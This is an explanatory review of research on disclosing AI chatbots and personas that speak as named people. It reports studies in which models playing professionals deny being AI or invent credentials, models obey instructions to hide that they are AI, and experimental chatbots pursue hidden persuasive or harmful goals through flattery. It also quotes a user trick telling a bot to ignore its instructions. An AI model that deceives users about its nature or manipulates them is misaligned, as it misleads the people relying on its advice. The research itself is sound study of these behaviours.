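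Supporters of regulation also worry about people who know a chatbot is artificial but get absorbed in the conversation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes an advocacy group, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which argues that an immersive conversation makes it difficult to judge a chatbot's information objectively. If so, interrupting the conversation with a reminder might help a CarynAI fan reconsider a piece of advice, even if the reminder told them nothing new. Some of the bereaved people Li and Lan interviewed used their knowledge that the AI was artificial to limit their involvement.

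For children, the suggestion to take a break may matter more than the statement that the chatbot is AI. The teenagers whose Reddit posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied knew their companions weren't human and still described dependence. Younger children may be less clear about this. Because SB 243 puts both messages in one reminder, researchers couldn't tell from a simple before-and-after comparison which one helped. They would need to give some children only the suggestion to take a break and others only the statement about AI.

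### Disclaimers that people take for honesty

A standing disclaimer often adds that the answers may be wrong. This warning is more useful than the word "AI" alone, but people may stop noticing it or take it as a good sign.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) explored both possibilities with 52 people. Each read about ten short passages on finance, health or AI, some with no disclaimer and others with one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. They rated how much they trusted each passage and how much the disclaimer influenced them. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5. Average ratings of the disclaimer's influence ranged from 3.12 for passages without one to 3.40 for passages with a bold one, and placement had no statistically significant effect.

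In Todkar's study, participants who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12, about the same as the 3.11 from those who saw banners on the AI passages. Participants without a disclaimer should have chosen 1, for no influence at all, so the question evidently measured something else, perhaps a general sense of having been careful. The similar scores therefore can't show whether anyone looked at the banners, although Todkar takes them as a sign that people ignored them.

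In written comments, some of Todkar's participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One wrote that it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. A few comments can't show how common this reaction is, but it could be a particular problem for named personas. If Lennybot says "I could be wrong about this" in Rachitsky's voice, a listener may take it as modesty from a host they like. The warning would then make him more appealing without leading anyone to check the advice.

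Other research gives reasons to doubt standing warnings. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, cites an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which an authoritative style increased trust in a chatbot, while warning people beforehand about possible inaccuracies didn't reduce it. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, note that labels can lose their effect as users get used to them. To measure this for a persona, researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks and see whether a warning that made them check answers at first still did so later.

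### How people ask whether they are talking to a bot

A caller to a phone line can't see a label, and an employee reading a message from the boss's account may not find one, but either can ask whether they are dealing with an AI. In *REALITYTEST* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute studied how people ask this. In a survey of 503 British adults, 62.6% said they had been unsure at some point whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service.

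The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries a series of imagined conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether the speaker was human. Only 31% of the 3,152 responses asked directly, for example "Are you human or an AI chatbot?". Another 18% asked about the speaker's life, such as whether they were married, and 11% asked for something a bot might not be able to do, such as a video call. About 3% tried a trick, such as telling the speaker to ignore its instructions and provide a pancake recipe. The remaining 37% didn't clearly ask about identity. Some of these people had misunderstood the task, while others looked for confirmation elsewhere or ended the conversation.

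Personal questions may expose an ordinary chatbot but work badly on a named persona. Its makers may have given it the person's biography, so it could correctly say whether Rachitsky is married. A video call is no longer a reliable test either, because a company can give the persona his face.

People also asked directly less often in dating scenarios, probably because the question would offend a real match. An employee who suspects that the chief executive's AI wrote a message has a similar problem, because asking "Is this really you?" would be awkward if the chief executive did write it.

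### How the chatbot answers

Diep tested whether AI models acknowledge being AI when they have a professional role. Each of 16 openly available models answered four questions about the source and limits of its expertise, 50 times under each of six sets of instructions. Another model then checked each of the 19,200 answers for an acknowledgment that it came from an AI.

| Role in the instructions | Answers that acknowledged AI |
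|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

The average for the four professional roles was 36.2%. Some models playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a residency and thousands of operations. When the first question asked how they had acquired their knowledge, models playing the neurosurgeon acknowledged being AI in only 3.8% of answers, compared with 35.4% for the financial adviser. The neurosurgeon's instructions mentioned fame and 25 years of experience, and Diep tried only one wording for each role, so the difference may come from the biography as much as from the profession.

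Gausen and colleagues asked models outright whether they were AI, which Diep's questions didn't do, and a role still made a large difference. With ordinary instructions, most of the six text models they tested answered that they were AI almost every time. When the instructions said only that the model was a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. Adding an instruction not to say it was AI brought the rate below 1.5% for every model.

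*REALITYTEST* used questions that real people had written and gave the models realistic roles, such as a bank's customer service agent. When asked directly, the 17 text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, with Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest. GPT-5.1 reached 86%, while OpenAI's older GPT-4o reached 13%. The rates for six speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. Newer models may answer differently. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model, so a user who gets an evasive reply has good reason to rephrase the question.

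If 31% of unsure users ask directly and the chatbot answers truthfully between 8% and 92% of the time, only about 2% to 28% of unsure users would learn the truth this way from a single exchange. Some of the others would learn it by asking indirectly, but a company can't rely on users to discover what it hasn't told them.

### What makes the answers more honest

Adding one sentence to a persona's instructions can make it much more likely to acknowledge being AI. When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions, acknowledgments rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritize honesty raised them only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was "roleplaying" as a neurosurgeon lowered them to 12.4%. Twelve of the sixteen models improved by more than 10 percentage points with the added sentence, but the change ranged from a fall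 of 8 points to a rise of nearly 90, so a maker would have to test the particular model and role.

A chatbot's maker can also instruct it, in one sentence, to hide that it is AI. In *REALITYTEST*, even the models with the best disclosure records said they were AI only 3% to 27% of the time when instructed never to say so. Gausen and colleagues put "Always disclose you are AI when asked" before such instructions, but the rate stayed below 25%.

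Gausen and colleagues therefore want the companies that build the models to make honesty about being AI harder to switch off. Training could reward truthful answers to identity questions and teach the model to resist instructions to lie. A separate filter could detect such questions and replace evasive answers. The researchers didn't test these proposals, but the high rates of honest answers under ordinary instructions suggest the goal is achievable. The protection would matter most for undisclosed impersonation, where a fraudster or an executive doesn't want to add a label.

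These three studies measured what models write. They didn't measure whether users who got an honest answer were then any better at judging the advice, and the models played invented roles rather than real people.

### Why users still don't know what Rachitsky thinks

Suppose a caller asks Lennybot whether to raise prices, and it recommends waiting until spring. It opened the call by saying that it isn't human, it warns that it can make mistakes, and it readily agrees that it's an AI. These statements would all be true even if Rachitsky had never discussed prices, so the caller still doesn't know whether he would recommend waiting.

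Gausen and colleagues deliberately limit their standard to whether the speaker is an AI. The standard requires a chatbot to answer truthfully if someone asks whether it is human, but allows it to say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" because that is a question about a role. This works for an invented girlfriend, who has no opinions outside the chat, but Lennybot can meet the standard and still misstate Rachitsky's actual opinions.

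An honest answer about being AI could even make misattribution worse. Diep counts a literal description of a model's training as acknowledging that it is AI, so "I was trained on hundreds of Lenny's interviews" would count. But that answer would also encourage the caller to think the advice about prices came from those interviews.

The caller could ask Lennybot, "Does Lenny really think that?", but the reply would come from the same model, and Diep's neurosurgeon personas show how badly a model can describe where its knowledge comes from. A model that invents a surgical residency could also invent a podcast episode. If Lennybot names an episode, the caller can at least look for it, but a reply like "I've always believed that" gives them nothing to look up.

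## Which disclosures change what people do with the advice?

Lennybot's callers already know they are talking to software. But if it recommended a billing service, they might not know that the service had paid for the recommendation, or that Rachitsky himself had never mentioned it. Learning either fact could change what they do with the advice.

Marketing researchers explain such changes with the idea of persuasion knowledge, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out in 1994. Over their lives, people build up beliefs about who tries to persuade them, why, and by what methods. When they realize that a message is meant to persuade them, what seemed like a friend's tip becomes a sales pitch, and they may start looking for flaws in it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes recognizing that something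 is advertising from understanding that it is meant to change one's mind. A notice can prompt either, but it adds little when people already know, as they do when a car dealer recommends a car.

### A notice of what the chatbot is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a notice of what the speaker is with a notice of what it is trying to do. In the study, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its instructions were to win support for a policy using facts and evidence, and to hide that goal.

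About a third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner during it. For the rest, the card also stated the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and said it had been instructed to conceal its aim. Their banner added that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion". The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen.

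| Notice | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (100-point scale) | Participants who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 | 7.5% |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 | 15.5% |

The similar shifts in the first two groups could mean that the experiment was too small to detect an effect of the label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. They decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would count as practically no effect, and the test ruled out anything larger. After they adjusted for participants' starting views, the label changed the shift by 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08), so it probably removed no more than about a sixth of the chatbot's influence.

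Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. They learned little from it because 98% to 99% of every group, including the one with no label, said they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one.

The fuller notice reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People who saw it were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, argued with it more in their heads and felt about 5 points colder toward it on a 100-point scale, but they were not significantly angrier. If the notice affected only the 79% who remembered it, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points. These results fit the theory of persuasion knowledge, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured the reactions after attitudes, so they can't show that awareness caused the resistance.

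The notice made people resist the chatbot, even though an automated check of 12,681 of its factual claims from the conversations rated 95.7% accurate. People may still have been right to be wary, because a list of true facts in favor of a policy can leave out the facts against it. But some may have rejected a sound argument, and there is no way to tell how many, because policy questions have no agreed correct answers to check against.

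The published data would allow a rough check of whether the notice helped people tell good arguments from bad ones. If it did, it should have reduced persuasion most on the issues where the chatbot was least accurate. Accuracy ranged from 83.5% of claims on one issue to 99.3% on another, but it was below 90% on only five of the 60 issues, so the check might miss a real difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report only that the notice's estimated effect went in the same direction on every issue.

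The size of the effect may also not carry over to named personas. The notice disclosed an aim, a method and an order to conceal the aim, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The order to conceal may have alarmed people most, and an honest persona would have no such order to disclose. A notice like "This assistant answers staff questions in Jeremy Allaire's style" would presumably provoke much less resistance. Participants also had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so nobody knows how many would have left as soon as they read the notice. The effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and a company could lie in one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want intent disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

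People who saw the fuller notice also found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties. If a persona had to disclose that it was steering fans toward a sponsor, the named person might lose some of the fans' goodwill. That would give the person a reason to refuse such deals, but also to keep the notice vague.

### Warnings during the conversation

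A notice at the start of a conversation can't show which parts of it are manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that appear during the conversation. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions, and used tactics such as flattery and appeals to authority.

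About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted them after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM also put a tag under each manipulative reply. Participants who clicked on a reply saw the manipulative words highlighted, with the name of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

Without warnings, participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's goal. With warnings, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The warnings also changed what people thought of the chatbot and whether they planned to act on its advice, both rated from 1 to 7:

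| Rating | No warnings | Warnings | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 | 0.85 |
| Had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 | 0.84 |
| Reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 | 0.78 |
| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 | 0.52 |
| Plan to act on at least some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 | 0.52 |

Participants' intended reliance on the chatbot fell less than their opinions of its ethics and intentions. Some evidently concluded that it was dishonest but still planned to use some of its advice. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a dishonest adviser can give some sensible advice. Participants with DISARM went along with the chatbot without resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged its motives in only 4.6%.

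Warning people during the conversation seems to work better than telling them afterward. When the researchers revealed the hidden goal to everyone at the end, participants who had seen no warnings lowered their intention to act on the advice from 4.24 to 3.63. This was still above the 3.23 that the warned group had reported before the disclosure. The chatbot may already have persuaded the unwarned participants of things they were slow to give up.

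Because the experiment had no honest chatbot, it can't show whether DISARM helps people tell good advice from bad. A participant who rejected everything after the first warning would have looked perfectly protected. The distrust may also have spread to AI assistants in general. By the end of the study, the warned participants' rating of whether such assistants have users' best interests in mind had fallen from 4.61 to 4.18, while the unwarned participants' rating had hardly changed (4.60 to 4.54), although both groups had learned of the manipulation by then.

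DISARM would also be hard to use on a real product. It identified tactics correctly because the chatbot planned each reply in advance and the interface could read the plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them little more often than chance. The company behind CarynAI could have built a similar system into its product, but it would have had little reason to warn customers that the chatbot was using flattery to keep them talking.

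Both experiments used chatbots instructed to persuade, and neither used a known identity. A caller who admires Rachitsky might ignore a warning that would make them distrust a stranger, or the warning might make them feel more betrayed.

### Paid recommendations from people that followers like

Influencers' sponsored posts offer some evidence on how admirers respond to such a notice. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, influencers should clearly disclose a payment, free product or other connection that could affect how much weight people give their endorsement, unless the audience would expect it. A payment for Lennybot to recommend a billing service would count. An endorsement must also reflect the endorser's honest opinion, a rule that would be harder to apply to Lennybot because the underlying model might recommend a product Rachitsky has no opinion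 on.

Eisend and colleagues combined 57 datasets on sponsorship disclosures in television, games, blogs and other media. A positive correlation in the table means the outcome was higher when people saw a disclosure.

| Outcome | Correlation with disclosure |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | 0.26 |
| Understanding that it is meant to persuade | 0.26 |
| Credibility | −0.13 |
| Attitude toward the brand | −0.11 |
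| Intention to buy or otherwise favor the brand | −0.02 (not significant) |

If the groups with and without a disclosure were the same size, a correlation of −0.11 corresponds to a drop of about 0.22 standard deviations in attitudes, while the correlation for intentions corresponds to only about 0.05. The intent notice in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had almost the same effect on attitudes, at 0.25 standard deviations. They didn't measure what people intended to do, so the notice may not have halved the effect on behavior, even though it halved the shift in attitudes. The DISARM warnings reduced intended reliance much more, but they exposed an adviser that was trying to harm its users, whereas a paid endorser may be recommending a good product.

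The wording of a disclosure seems to matter. Disclosures that mentioned persuasive intent correlated at 0.45 with understanding that intent, compared with 0.20 for other disclosures. But only six estimates were for the more explicit wording, and those studies may have differed in other ways.

Research on influencers alone is similarly mixed. *Sponsored!* (2026), a review of 46 experiments, concludes that disclosures generally help people recognize influencers' advertising, but can make it more persuasive, less persuasive or neither. MediaCat reports a 2025 meta-analysis that found no significant direct effect of sponsorship disclosure on marketing outcomes. One industry explanation is that viewers take the notice as a sign of legitimacy. The Advertising Research Foundation's *When Virtual Influencers Disclose Sponsorships* (2025) analyzed more than 48,000 comments on Lil Miquela's posts and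 linked disclosures with more positive comments. However, commenters may be her keenest fans, and her managers chose which posts would be sponsored.

A strong bond with an influencer may weaken the effect of a disclosure even when people notice it. Breves, Liebers and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond likes*, describe earlier research in which a parasocial relationship had no significant effect on whether people recognized advertising but made them judge it more kindly. Followers who trust an influencer tend to assume that she promotes a product because she really uses it, even when they know she is paid. Sundermann and Munnukka (2022), in *Hope You're Not Totally Commercial!*, likewise found that recognizing a post as advertising has negative effects partly because it lowers the influencer's credibility, and that the bond affects this process.

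But Sheng, Lee and Lan (2023), in *Parasocial relationships with micro influencers*, found that followers' bond with an influencer had less influence on their behavior when they saw unfavorable comments from other people. This may be because motives are easier to excuse than results. A fan can decide that a paid influencer is still sincere, but sincerity doesn't help if other customers report that the shampoo made their hair fall out. If fans of a named persona react in the same way, telling them how often it has been wrong might change what they do more than telling them who pays for it, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

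### Which words are really the named person's?

The Allaire skill may have no sponsor and no hidden goal, but its users don't know whether an answer came from Allaire's own writing or how far they can rely on it. If a notice works by supplying missing information, it should disclose both.

Andersson and Elmqvist propose provenance disclosure, which would separate what the person wrote from what the model inferred. For example, an agent could add "this reflects what she wrote in the project brief" to an answer, and colleagues could then read the brief. The agent would also show when its material about the person doesn't cover a question. They haven't yet tested these designs on users.

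The software behind a persona can easily list the passages it retrieved, but showing that the answer follows from them is harder. If a caller asks whether to raise prices, Lennybot might retrieve an episode in which Rachitsky discussed annual contracts, then recommend waiting until spring. The link to the episode would be genuine, but Rachitsky might have said nothing in it about timing. A useful notice would quote the relevant sentence and mark the rest of the answer as the model's inference. Someone would also have to check, at least in a sample of answers, that the quotation supports the advice.

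Marking only some answers can also mislead people about the unmarked ones, as labels on AI images did in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment. If Lennybot marked only its inferences and missed a few, callers might take those few for Rachitsky's own views. Marking his own views too, and adding a third mark for "source unclear", would reduce this risk.

A simpler notice would be "Allaire has not reviewed this answer", which would remind employees that he hasn't committed himself to anything. But he reviews almost none of the skill's answers, so the notice would appear on almost all of them and wouldn't help employees choose between them. The notice would be more informative if he approved some answers in advance, such as those to the fifty questions staff ask most often. None of these studies tests such a notice, so its effect on reliance is unknown.

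### How often the persona agrees with the person

A maker could also publish how often the persona's answers match the named person's, tested on decisions left out of the persona's material. Park and colleagues' agents scored about 69% on one measure and 85% on another, so a maker could choose whichever measure made its product look best. An honest maker would also publish how often the underlying model matches the person without that material, and how often the person gives the same answer when asked again.

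Even an accurate agreement rate is of limited use if it is the same for every answer. If Lennybot gives 100 answers, it might base 40 on something Rachitsky published, with 36 of those matching his view, and infer the other 60, with 36 of those matching too. "72% agreement" would be correct overall, but a caller who accepted every answer would still wrongly attribute 28 of them to him. A caller who knew which answers were inferred could accept only the 40 based on his work, and just 4 of those would be wrong. They would miss 36 correct answers unless they checked the inferred ones elsewhere. Separate rates for pricing, hiring and other subjects could help in the same way.

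Some evidence suggests that people respond to figures like these. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust in it, but that the effect could change once they saw how accurate it was in practice. In that study, accuracy meant how often the model's predictions were correct, not how often it agreed with a person. Someone who wants good advice would also need to know how often Rachitsky's own advice works.

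### Saying when it is unsure

An AI can express uncertainty about some answers and not others, which may help people judge which ones to rely on. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were less likely to follow its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

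When an AI speaks as a named person, it can be unclear whom "I" refers to. If Lennybot says "I'm not sure" in Rachitsky's voice, Rachitsky himself may have doubts about the subject, the model may have found nothing he wrote about it, or the model may have found his view but be unsure that it applies. A caller would respond differently to each. "I couldn't find anything Lenny has said about this, so this is general advice" would be clearer and less likely to come across as modesty. But this wording helps only if the model is unsure when it should be, because a model that is confident about an opinion it invented will present it without any warning.

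### Making people decide first

Another approach is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think, one of which was having them wait for the advice. Among 199 people, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

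Later work suggests that deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong.

Andersson and Elmqvist doubt that such methods will work when the AI represents a colleague, because the methods assume a socially neutral relationship between user and system. An employee who writes down "launch in June" and then reads that the Allaire skill recommends September has created a record of disagreeing with the boss. If Allaire can see that record, the employee may write something vague or guess what he would want. Keeping first answers private would reduce the pressure. An easy way to pass doubts to the real person would help only if employees could use it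 without embarrassment.

The table compares the disclosures, with deciding first included as an alternative to a notice. "Known person" means someone whose identity participants already knew.

| Disclosure | What it tells the user | Effect on trust | Effect on reliance | Does it separate good advice from bad? | Tested with a known person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity label | The speaker is AI | Lower closeness if people had assumed a human; otherwise little | Often no detectable effect on persuasion | No good evidence; slightly worse judgment of news posts in one experiment | Partly: the Wade test used real CEOs' answers but measured only ratings |
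| Reminder or general disclaimer | The speaker is still AI, or may be wrong | Little or none detected | No detectable effect of a constant AI banner | Not shown | No |
| Intent disclosure | What the AI is set up to achieve | Chatbot seems colder and more manipulative | Shift in attitudes about half as large; actions not measured | Not shown; most of the chatbot's claims were accurate | No |
| Warnings about each tactic | How a reply may be manipulating the user | Large drop in belief that the AI is ethical and well-meaning | Belief shift 78% smaller; smaller drop in intention to act | Not shown; every chatbot had a harmful goal | No |
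| Sponsorship disclosure | Someone paid for the recommendation | Slightly lower credibility | No significant effect on intentions | Not shown | Yes, with influencers' followers, but not with AI personas |
| Provenance disclosure | Which words are the person's and which the model inferred | Unknown | Unknown | Could help with attribution; proposed only | No |
| "Not reviewed" notice | The person hasn't approved the answer | Unknown | Unknown | Only if the person has reviewed some answers; proposed only | No |
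| Agreement rate | How often the persona matches the person | Stated accuracy affects trust in other AI models | Unknown for personas | Could help if it varies by subject; proposed only for personas | No |
| Expressed uncertainty | Which answers are doubtful | Lower confidence in the AI | Less agreement with its answers | Some evidence: people gave more correct answers | No |
| Deciding first | Nothing new, but users form their own view | Lower ratings of the system | Less reliance on wrong advice, sometimes on right advice too | Mixed | No |
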